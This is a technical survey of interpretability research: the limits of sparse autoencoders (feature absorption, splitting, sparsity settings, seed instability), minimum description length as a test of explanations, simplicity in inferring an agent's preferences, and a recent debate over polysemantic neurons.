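An ordinary SAE can miss the solution even when it is unique. Wang and colleagues generated data from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time, a setting that almost certainly satisfies the spark condition. They matched each learned direction to a true one and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 for a standard SAE, compared with 0.81 for their version, which encourages the latents to appear in a fixed order.

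Nelson and colleagues set aside the question of true features and ask whether two separately trained SAEs will agree with each other. They prove that the two dictionaries and their codes will nearly match, apart from the order and sign of the latents, under these assumptions:

- both SAEs reconstruct activations with little error;
- a relaxed version of RIP holds for the latents active on any two inputs taken together;
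- latents appear in varied combinations, so that no two always occur together;
- their strengths vary over a continuous range.

The relaxed condition covers only groups that occur in the data, so it is practical to estimate. It would detect the problem with a, b and c if one input used a and b and another used c, because those three directions can cancel.

Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents, so two SAEs with the same dictionary may still explain an input differently. In the running example, one encoder could represent (1, 1) as a + b and the other as 1.414c. Even if two SAEs have the same directions and codes, both may be wrong. For example, the same L1 penalty might lead both to learn c when the network uses a and b.

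### Testing the assumptions on real activations

Researchers can measure reconstruction error directly, and it is far from zero. Nelson and colleagues scaled the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, to a length of 1. A standard TopK SAE had an average squared error of 0.166, and their most accurate version had an error of 0.148. Their theorem guarantees close agreement only as this error approaches zero.

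The same version did very well on artificial data generated from 4,096 random directions, with a squared error of 0.001 and an overlap of 0.997 between the sets of active latents in two training runs. On Pythia the overlap was 0.375. The relaxed RIP score was only slightly worse on Pythia, so that condition probably doesn't explain the difference. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution, but it's also possible that real activations aren't sparse combinations of fixed directions.

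Assumptions about co-occurrence are harder to test, because researchers can observe only the SAE's latents, which the objective has already shaped. Dorrell derives conditions that any optimal L1 dictionary must satisfy. They imply that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another is active. A "Labrador" latent therefore can't coexist with a "dog" latent that fires on every mention of a dog, even if the network represents both.

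Dorrell checked this on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text used to train the SAE. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The result on familiar text shows that the SAE meets this requirement of its objective there. GPT-2 could still have hierarchical features, since the objective would have removed them from the dictionary anyway.

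Peng and colleagues test their postulate less directly, by checking what should follow if it is true. They prove that an SAE with too few latents still recovers the most common features, provided it allows the right number of active latents and no feature is always accompanied by another. Under these conditions, the SAE recovers any feature that appears more often than a constant multiple of T(m), where m is the number of latents and T(m) is the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common.

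If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the guarantee covers only a number of features proportional to √m, where m is the number of latents. With 16,384 latents and a constant of 1, that would be about 128 features. SAEs recovered a much larger proportion in simulations. A separate theorem extends the result to parent and child features such as "dog" and "Labrador", but it guarantees only which inputs activate each latent, not the latent's exact direction.

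The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and tested three predictions.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Small SAEs share many features with all larger ones | About 70% of directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in each of the five larger sizes |
| SAEs trained on different data share features | 26% to 59% of directions matched |
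| Very large SAEs recover both broad and narrow features | Average recovery was best at the two largest sizes, for word prefixes, places and species |

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without assuming sparsity, served as a comparison for the second prediction. At most 15% of its directions matched across datasets, and the median was 1%. Similar data alone therefore doesn't explain the agreement between SAEs.

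These results suggest a stable structure in the activations, but the test for a match was generous. Two directions matched if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. By that standard c would match both a and b, since its cosine with each is 0.707. A similarity that high almost never arises by chance in thousands of dimensions, but a matched direction could still be a mixture of two features.

The third test also shows how much the results depend on how many latents can be active at once. In one model, a latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more latents at once. The sparsity limit had caused the dip, which a researcher might have attributed to the model.

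None of the three tests altered the model's activations, so they don't show that the model computes with these directions. Peng and colleagues also leave the internal activations of ordinary language models for future work.

### Making the network sparse

Sparsity is a safer assumption when the researcher builds it into the network. In the earlier network with two identical units, minimising L0 wrongly selected an explanation that used only one. If training had penalised non-zero weights, the network might have ended up with weights of 2 and 0. An explanation with one active unit would then be true, though the researcher would still need to look inside the network to find out which unit was active.

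Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took this approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training small language models on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero throughout training. Whereas an SAE limits how many latents are active in the description of an activation, weight sparsity limits how many connections the network has, so each unit can read from and write to only a few others.

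The researchers then searched for the smallest circuits that could do simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. On average these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar training loss. Some were small enough to trace by hand from input to output. A circuit search can still return more than one answer, but it has fewer connections to choose among because the network itself is sparse, not only the explanation.

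A sparse model needs far more computation than a dense one to reach the same ability. This approach also explains the sparse model rather than the dense one, and Sheng and Fu's comparison of a dense and a sparse model gives no reason to assume that the two use the same mechanisms. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model by training maps between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse partner. A researcher could then change a feature in the sparse model and transfer the change to the dense one. Their results with this method were preliminary.

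## When does sparsity pick a wrong or arbitrary explanation?

Most language models are dense, so researchers who want a sparse description of one have to impose sparsity with a penalty. This penalty can favour a false description over the true one, and every training run then tends to repeat the mistake. In other cases, many descriptions score almost equally well, and which one the SAE learns depends on its random starting weights. Retraining with a new seed reveals these arbitrary choices, but not errors that the penalty favours.

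### Why a general latent stays silent

Features often form hierarchies, in which one appears only when another does. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for the word "short", and suppose the two are perpendicular. The activation is then a + b on "short" and a on other S-words. Two different pairs of latents reconstruct both activations exactly.

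| | Separate latents | Merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | a and b | a and (a + b)/1.414 |
| Active on other S-words | a | a |
| Active on "short" | a and b, at strength 1 each | Only the merged latent, at strength 1.414 |
| L0 on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| L1 on "short" | 2 | 1.414 |

The merged version is sparser by both measures and reconstructs just as well, so the penalty favours it. But the "starts with S" latent no longer activates on a word that starts with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

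They prove that the penalty also rewards partial absorption. Let δ run from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). When both features are present, the general latent fires at strength 1 − δ, and the specific latent's direction is b + δa. Reconstruction stays perfect for every δ. If both features appear with probability p, and the general one appears alone with probability q, the average L1 cost is

p(2 − δ) + q,

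which falls as δ rises. The proof exaggerates the saving, because it lets the specific latent's direction grow longer than 1. With directions of length 1, the cost on "short" is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.414.

Training does produce this solution. The researchers generated data from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all of them. The researchers then made a specific feature, present in 5% of inputs, appear only when a more general one, present in 25%, was also there. The general feature's latent stopped firing on that 5%. When the general feature's strength varied slightly, its latent usually still fired alongside the specific one, but weakly, at 0.22 instead of 1 in one example.

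The team found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using the published Gemma Scope SAEs. One latent fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a second latent fires instead. The second latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to a probe for "starts with S" as the first latent's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Setting the second latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than zeroing any other latent did. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the second latent, zeroing it had no significant effect.

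Chanin and colleagues detected absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in SAEs with more latents or fewer active at once. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only clear cases, where one latent has a much larger effect than the rest and the general latent does not fire at all. Absorption may be one reason why Dorrell found no latent in GPT-2 small that fires only when another does. Because of absorption, a latent's failure to fire is poor evidence that the feature is absent, which matters if someone wants to use a latent to detect deceptive behaviour.

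### Splits and compounds

A larger dictionary can also split a general feature into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In one Gemma Scope SAE, one latent fires on words that start with a lowercase "l" and another on words that start with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm if the researcher finds all the parts, because together they still cover the general feature. Chanin and colleagues detect it by checking whether adding one more latent to a probe markedly improves the probe's performance. With absorption, the exceptions are much harder to find because they may be scattered among many latents for individual words.

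Sparsity can also combine independent features, as it did with "French" and "legal text". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, so two fire on a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, so only one has to fire.

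Leask and colleagues moved latents between SAEs of different sizes to find out what larger SAEs add. Eight of these SAEs were trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small and had between 768 and 98,304 latents. If adding a latent from a larger SAE reduced a smaller one's reconstruction error, the latent supplied information the smaller SAE lacked. If it increased the error, the latent overlapped with those already there, and the same information was counted twice. The larger SAEs contained both kinds of latent. Some of the overlapping ones resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent.

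Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents. It broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The original latent can therefore be divided further, but the parts aren't necessarily the model's own units, because they come from another sparsity penalty with the same biases. A larger dictionary both captures features that a smaller one missed and creates latents that combine several features, so Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

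### The wrong number of active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0, the number of active latents, has a correct value, and that latents stop representing single features when L0 is set wrong. Researchers often treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off between accurate reconstruction and a simple description, since activating more latents improves reconstruction but complicates the description.

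A low limit can make an SAE reconstruct better with a latent that mixes two features than with a correct one. For example, suppose feature b appears alone half the time and together with a perpendicular feature a the other half, always at strength 1, and the limit lets only b's latent fire. If that latent points along b, the correct direction, the squared error is 0 when b is alone and 1 when a is also present, an average of 0.5. If it tilts about 32° towards a, the errors become 0.28 and 0.11, an average of 0.19.

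Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw this in artificial data with five features, two of them active on average. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents over a batch, so the limit can be a fraction. With a limit of 2, the SAE recovered every feature. With a limit of 1.8, training moved the SAE away from the true features, even though it had started there. Each latent tilted towards features that tended to occur with its own feature and away from features that tended not to.

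They then used 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE limited to five active latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and here that comparison would have rejected the correct dictionary. A limit of 18 also mixed features but left many latents correct, while a limit of 5 affected all of them. An SAE whose limit was lowered from 20 to 11 found the true features, but one whose limit was raised from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents.

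Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, so the paper uses a proxy, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latent directions, which should rise when latents mix the same features. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes that could read only a few latents also worked best at an L0 of around 200, averaged over more than 100 tasks. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

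The proxy is better at ruling out very low values than at finding the best one, because some of its curves are almost flat over a wide range. There may also be no single best value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that one limit can be too high for some latents and too low for others. In the earlier absorption study, the clearest first-letter latents in Gemma-2-2B came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, but the results varied by letter, and the two studies used different kinds of SAE and different tasks.

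### Same data, different latents

To measure how much of an SAE's output is arbitrary, researchers train several SAEs that differ only in their random seed and look for latents that reappear. The latents have no meaningful order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired latents across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. They matched the encoder weights and the decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

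In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only about 30% of them. On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42%, even though both were trained on the same data in the same order. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent paired with it in another SAE had almost nothing in common with it.

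SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Agreement also rose with longer training and fell with more latents or a larger k. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the training objective's many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve. Training stops at whichever one it reaches from its starting weights.

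Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. They counted a latent as present in another SAE if any of that SAE's directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. This test doesn't compare encoders, so the 75% figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's.

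The latents that rarely recurred were mostly about surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. The unstable latents' directions also occupied a smaller region of the activation space, and this region was similar from run to run. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

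A three-dimensional example shows how a region can recur when its latents don't. One SAE might describe the space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another uses three directions that include (0.577, 0.577, 0.577). That direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.577 with each of the first three, so it counts as unmatched, even though both sets can describe every point in the space. In such cases the region is the proper result to report, just as "any a and b that sum to 2" was the proper answer for the two identical units. But the region in GPT-2 has an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's by the paper's measure, compared with about 80% for stable latents, so knowing only the region tells a researcher little about any particular feature.

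### Predicting which latents will recur

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to identify stable latents from a single run. They trained three SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M for each of three values of k. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs.

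| k | Latents that fired often enough to analyse | Stable, as a share of all latents |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Most latents were dead or nearly dead at k = 256, but that doesn't explain the whole drop, because only about 16% of the rest were stable.

The prediction used six statistics, including how often a latent fires and how close its direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. At k = 64, the six together ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 82% for closeness to neighbours alone and 61% for firing frequency alone. Latents closer to their neighbours tended to be more stable. The researchers had expected the opposite, that every run would find an isolated direction and that crowded regions would leave more room for arbitrary choices.

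Crowding might make it easier to find some match above 0.7. To check this, the researchers compared when the matched latents fired and found a median correlation of 0.90 between their activations, while the second-best matches showed almost no correlation. The predictor also worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 it did worse than chance until the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model.

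A larger k can make rare latents less reliable within a single SAE too. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether latents that fire on a text still fire on a paraphrase of it. As k rose from 32 to 128 in SAEs for GPT-2, the rate for rare latents fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, while reconstruction improved. Rare latents often barely make the top k, so a small change in wording can push them out. A new training objective that kept their activations above those of the latents closest to displacing them recovered 8.8 percentage points.

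These results conflict with the advice to raise L0. A low L0 encourages absorption and mixing, but a high L0 makes latents less repeatable, at least in TopK SAEs. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because 256 active latents is half the number of dimensions in the Pythia-70M layer, while the suggested L0 of about 200 came from larger models.

### Attempts to make latents repeatable

One proposed remedy is to train latents in a fixed order. Wang and colleagues do this by requiring the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on to each reconstruct the activation as well as possible. In Gemma-2-2B, this made the early latents more consistent across seeds, but average agreement over all 4,096 latents was lower than for Matryoshka SAEs, which apply the same idea to a few nested groups of latents. Fixing the order can't by itself improve agreement, because latents are matched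 across seeds regardless of order. Any benefit must come from the extra pressure on early latents to be useful, which is much weaker for later latents.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a squared penalty on the SAE's weights, much as the elastic net adds one to L1. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the proportion of live latents shared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also killed about 90% of the latents. At k = 40, one regularised SAE kept 1,699 of 16,384 latents, and 35% of those is about 600. Under 2% of the full dictionary is at most about 330, so the number of shared latents may have only roughly doubled, while the proportion rose about seventeenfold.

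They also tested steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to see whether the model's text changes as expected. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, but that comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 regularised latents, for which the automatic system produced no valid explanation. If we count those as failures, the rate is 8.0%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer latents, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they didn't train one to check.

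Gerasimov and colleagues took the more direct approach of pooling the latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates and building a new SAE from those most likely to recur. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard one. This is the most convincing of the three remedies because it improved repeatability without an obvious loss of accuracy, but it requires training several SAEs first. In a related test, further training moved some latents back towards less repeatable directions, so those directions probably help with reconstruction.

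### Agreement is not evidence of use

All these remedies are meant to make SAEs agree, but SAEs can agree and still be wrong. For example, absorption may leave the same gap in every run's "starts with S" latent. In Wang and colleagues' artificial data, standard SAEs agreed with one another slightly more than Matryoshka SAEs with fixed groups did (0.57 against 0.54), but matched the true directions slightly less well (0.48 against 0.50).

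SAEs can also agree because they were initialised the same way. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that all of its SAEs had started from the same seed. An earlier study had matched latents across layers of those models, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably contributed to its results.

Even a correct and stable latent may represent something the model does not use. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations, so it would find x in the unused unit h1, just as a probe would.

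Gerasimov and colleagues provide some evidence that stable latents matter to the model. They replaced GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions that left out some of the latents, then measured how much worse the model predicted the next word. Leaving out stable latents worsened predictions far more than leaving out four times as many unstable ones, a ratio they chose because unstable latents fire less often. This result is an average over large groups, so testing a claim about a particular latent still requires intervening on that latent, as with the one for "short". Failure to recur is also not enough reason to dismiss a latent, since the model may use the region it belongs to even if each SAE divides that region differently.

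## Is the simplest explanation the right one?

Sparsity is only one measure of simplicity, and a dictionary that has a separate entry for every data point can be as sparse as possible without being simple. Researchers who prefer the simplest explanation therefore have to say what they are counting and why a low count should make an explanation more likely to be true.

### Counting bits

Minimum description length (MDL) scores an explanation by the bits needed to write it down plus the bits needed to write down what it leaves unexplained. Suppose a researcher wants to record which of 1,024 texts activate a certain unit. Writing yes or no for each text takes 1,024 bits. A rule such as "fires on French" might take 50 bits. If the rule is wrong about 10 texts, listing them takes another 10 bits each (2¹⁰ = 1,024), for a total of 150. An elaborate rule with no exceptions might take 200 bits, so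 the short, imperfect rule is better by this measure.

More data can reverse the result. With 16,384 texts, the short rule would have about 160 exceptions at 14 bits each, for a total of 2,290 bits, while the elaborate rule would still take 200 bits.

MDL also has a Bayesian interpretation. If we give each explanation E a prior probability of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, the most probable explanation of the data x is the one that minimises

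−log₂ P(E) − log₂ P(x | E).

The left-hand term is the length of the explanation, and the right-hand term is the length of the data given the explanation. An explanation 10 bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable, so it has to make the data 1,024 times more probable than its rival does to end up equally probable.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied MDL to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend who has the SAE's decoder. For each input, the sender has to say which latents are active and how strongly, which takes at most about

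L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits,

where D is the number of latents in the dictionary and B is the number of bits used for each strength. A lower L0 usually requires a larger dictionary to keep the same accuracy, and a larger dictionary makes each active latent more expensive to identify.

The paper illustrates this with GPT-2, using 7 bits for each activation strength. A published SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. At the sparse extreme, with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, the paper reports 13,993 bits. Its formula gives about 2,006, which is still more than the SAE needs, but by a much smaller margin.

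The comparison also leaves out some of the bits the SAE needs. The 1,405 bits don't cover the decoder or the 7% of the variance in the activations that the SAE fails to capture. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the decoder because it only has to be described once, so its share of the bits per token becomes negligible with enough data. This is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size, but not for one that grows with the data. By the formula, a dictionary that simply listed a billion observed activations would need only about 37 bits per token (7 for the strength and 30 to pick the entry). It is a bad explanation because the dictionary itself takes another 5,376 bits per entry, which the formula doesn't count.

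One experiment compared the description lengths of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes, all trained to the same reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. The sparsest SAEs learned latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the densest learned small fragments. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

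### When the sparsest code is longer

The sparsest code isn't always the shortest, even with two features. Take "French" and "legal text" again, and suppose that each is present in half of all texts, independently of the other. One SAE has a latent for each. Another has three latents that are never active together: French only, legal only, and both. To record whether a latent is active takes

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

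bits on average, where p is the proportion of texts that activate it.

| | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent is active on | 50% of texts | 25% of texts |
| Average L0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average bits | 2 | 2.43 |

The version with three latents is sparser but takes more bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues use this set-up to argue that minimising description length can prevent needless feature splitting, but the result depends on how often the features occur together. If 45% of texts have both properties and 5% have each one alone, two latents still need 2 bits, while three need 1.57. Minimising description length would then produce a "French legal text" latent, even if the network represents language and style separately.

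The calculation records each latent separately because Ayonrinde and colleagues want people to be able to understand each one without reference to the others, a requirement they call independent additivity. A more efficient code could use the fact that the three latents are never active together. In the independent case it would need exactly 2 bits, the same as the code for two latents. An assumption about how people read explanations therefore breaks the tie, and that assumption is not evidence about how the network computes.

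### Why simplicity might indicate truth

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with two groups that analysed the same algorithmic task and reached explanations that both seemed valid but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. To help researchers choose in such cases, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues" from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science. These include accuracy, fruitfulness (success on data that were not available when someone devised the explanation), unification of separate observations, appeal to general laws, and simplicity.

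The simplicity of an explanation can be measured in three ways. Parsimony counts its entities, conciseness is its description length, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently. If "French" and "legal text" usually occur together, for example, an explanation with two latents is more parsimonious, but one with three is more concise.

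A related virtue, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is that a good explanation is hard to vary. An explanation E has this virtue if no small edit increases

log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability it gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. This is nearly the MDL formula with the signs reversed. If someone can rescue an explanation from any awkward result by adding a clause, each clause increases k(E) and should count against it.

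Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanatory virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth. If simplicity is such a virtue, we have a reason to prefer simple explanations. The definition doesn't show that it is one, so they rely on the four philosophical accounts and make their conclusion conditional on those accounts being right. They also argue that networks compress information about the world as they learn to generalise, and that a good explanation should uncover the structures that do the compressing.

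Probability theory supplies a stronger argument for one kind of simplicity. An explanation that allows 4,096 equally likely outcomes gives each a probability of 1/4,096, while one that allows only two gives each a probability of 1/2. If both allow the observed outcome, the data favour the more restrictive explanation by 2,048 to 1. This argument doesn't need a prior preference for simplicity, because the restrictive explanation gains its advantage by ruling out outcomes that didn't occur.

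When observations underdetermine a network's mechanism, the rival explanations give everything observed the same probability, so the data cannot favour one over another. The choice then depends entirely on the explanations' prior probabilities, which already include any preference for simplicity.

### Ties, languages and training

Some rival explanations are equally simple because they are symmetric. In the earlier network with two copies of the input, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are both wrong, and their descriptions are equally long in any language that treats the two units alike.

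The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, which is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But if two explanations differ in length by less than that amount, switching languages can change which one is shorter.

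Absorption shows how this affects SAEs. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, the general latent should fire on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, but absorption cuts the general latent's rate to 20%. Treating each latent as on or off gives the following average bits per input.

| How latents are recorded | Correct | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent separately | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Specific latent only when the general one is on | 0.99 | Not possible |

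When each latent is recorded separately, the wrong, absorbed dictionary has the shorter description, so replacing sparsity with description length doesn't remove absorption. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose arranging latents in trees, where a child can be active only if its parent is. In that language, the correct dictionary has the shorter description. But a language designed for latents that are never active together would reduce the absorbed dictionary's description length to 0.99 as well. A researcher has to know already whether the network's features form a hierarchy to choose among these languages.

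Finally, ordinary training rewards correct outputs but does not require the mechanism behind them to be simple. For example, an accurate account of name-copying in GPT-2 small has to include the backup heads, even though the main heads are enough to copy the name. Researchers have more reason to expect small circuits in networks trained to be sparse, like those of Gao and colleagues.

### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

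Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity is also not enough to work out what an agent wants, even for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation. They describe an agent by a reward R, which scores what happens, and a planner p, which turns a reward into behaviour. The agent's complete behaviour is a policy π, a rule that gives its action in each situation. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

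Suppose a customer always orders coffee rather than tea. All these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Choose the best option | Coffee is better |
| Choose the worst option | Tea is better |
| Order coffee regardless of the reward | Neither matters |

The proof shows why simplicity won't pick out the top row, even if it seems like the only natural explanation. K stands for the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

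1. Take any pair that fits, including the intended one. Applying the planner to the reward gives the behaviour, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c, where c is the fixed cost of an instruction to apply one to the other.
2. Build a degenerate pair directly from the behaviour. One option is a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π, with a reward of zero everywhere. Another is a planner that always takes the highest-scoring action, with a reward of 1 for whatever π would do and 0 for anything else. Reversing both of these gives a planner that takes the lowest-scoring action and a reward that penalises whatever π would do.
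3. Each degenerate pair needs only π and a short fixed instruction, so its length is at most K(π) + c′.
4. It follows that the length of a degenerate pair is at most K(p, R) + c + c′.

However complicated the agent is, the degenerate pairs are at most a fixed amount longer than the intended one. They may well be shorter. If the intended explanation of someone's behaviour is that they want to be healthy but sometimes give in to temptation, it has to include information about which actions are mistakes, which the degenerate pairs can leave out.

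The constants c and c′ depend on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which sensible planners are very short. That would make the intended pair the simplest, but only because the designer had already decided which planners were sensible.

An observer needs a further assumption to break the tie, for example that people usually choose well in familiar situations, or that regret is a sign of a mistake. A customer's remark "I wish I'd had tea" is evidence about their goals only if we assume that such remarks are sincere. The remark is itself part of the behaviour, so a degenerate pair can reproduce it.

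Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested assumptions of this kind in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner of a simulated agent, either by supplying the true rewards for some tasks or by assuming that the agent was close to optimal. This method could recover rewards better than assuming the wrong bias. But the learned planner was an approximation, and its errors reduced accuracy more than the added flexibility improved it.

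Examining an agent's internals rules out some of the pairs. If a network scores each option and picks the highest, changing the scores can change its choice, which refutes the explanation that it orders coffee regardless of the scores. The reversed pair remains possible, because picking the highest score is equivalent to reversing every sign and picking the lowest. Whether a high score means that the agent wants the option depends on how we label the mechanism.

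### The neuron for cats and cars

In October 2026, interpretability researchers began to argue about a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. The neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited it as a reason to think neurons are not natural units for human understanding, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* reports that the neuron also responds to cat legs, and that nobody knew of a shared feature behind the responses. The leading explanation was superposition, which encouraged researchers to study sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents instead of neurons.

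Cammarata rejects that explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works at the AI company Goodfire and helped discover some of the evidence he now reinterprets. In an extract in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, he looks again at the familiar grid of cats and cars and decides within seconds that the neuron detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation. The Hindustan Times reports that pool tables activate it but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't.

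Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity has a similar explanation, which he calls recursive generalisation. As a neuron develops, it starts to detect things related to what it already detects. One language-model neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

In 2023 his project at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL were interpretable. The Hindustan Times reports that he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated meaning when negative counts as two clean poles.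 thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and the Qwen figures as preliminary, and acknowledges that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. His experiments with InceptionV1 are better evidence against superposition. He retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. If a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated features together, a network of the same size should still have had the problem. This doesn't establish what the original cat-and-car neuron detects, though.

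Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This disagreement is about the description language. "V shape" is one item in a language that has a word for it, but "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" count as one item only if we group them by their shared history. Under minimum description length (MDL), each offshoot adds bits to the description whether or not we call the result one job. An account that can add an offshoot for any surprising input is also easy to vary.

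### What the follow-up studies measured

In Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (10 November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, known as experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single computational role or one that clearly outweighed the others, although the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

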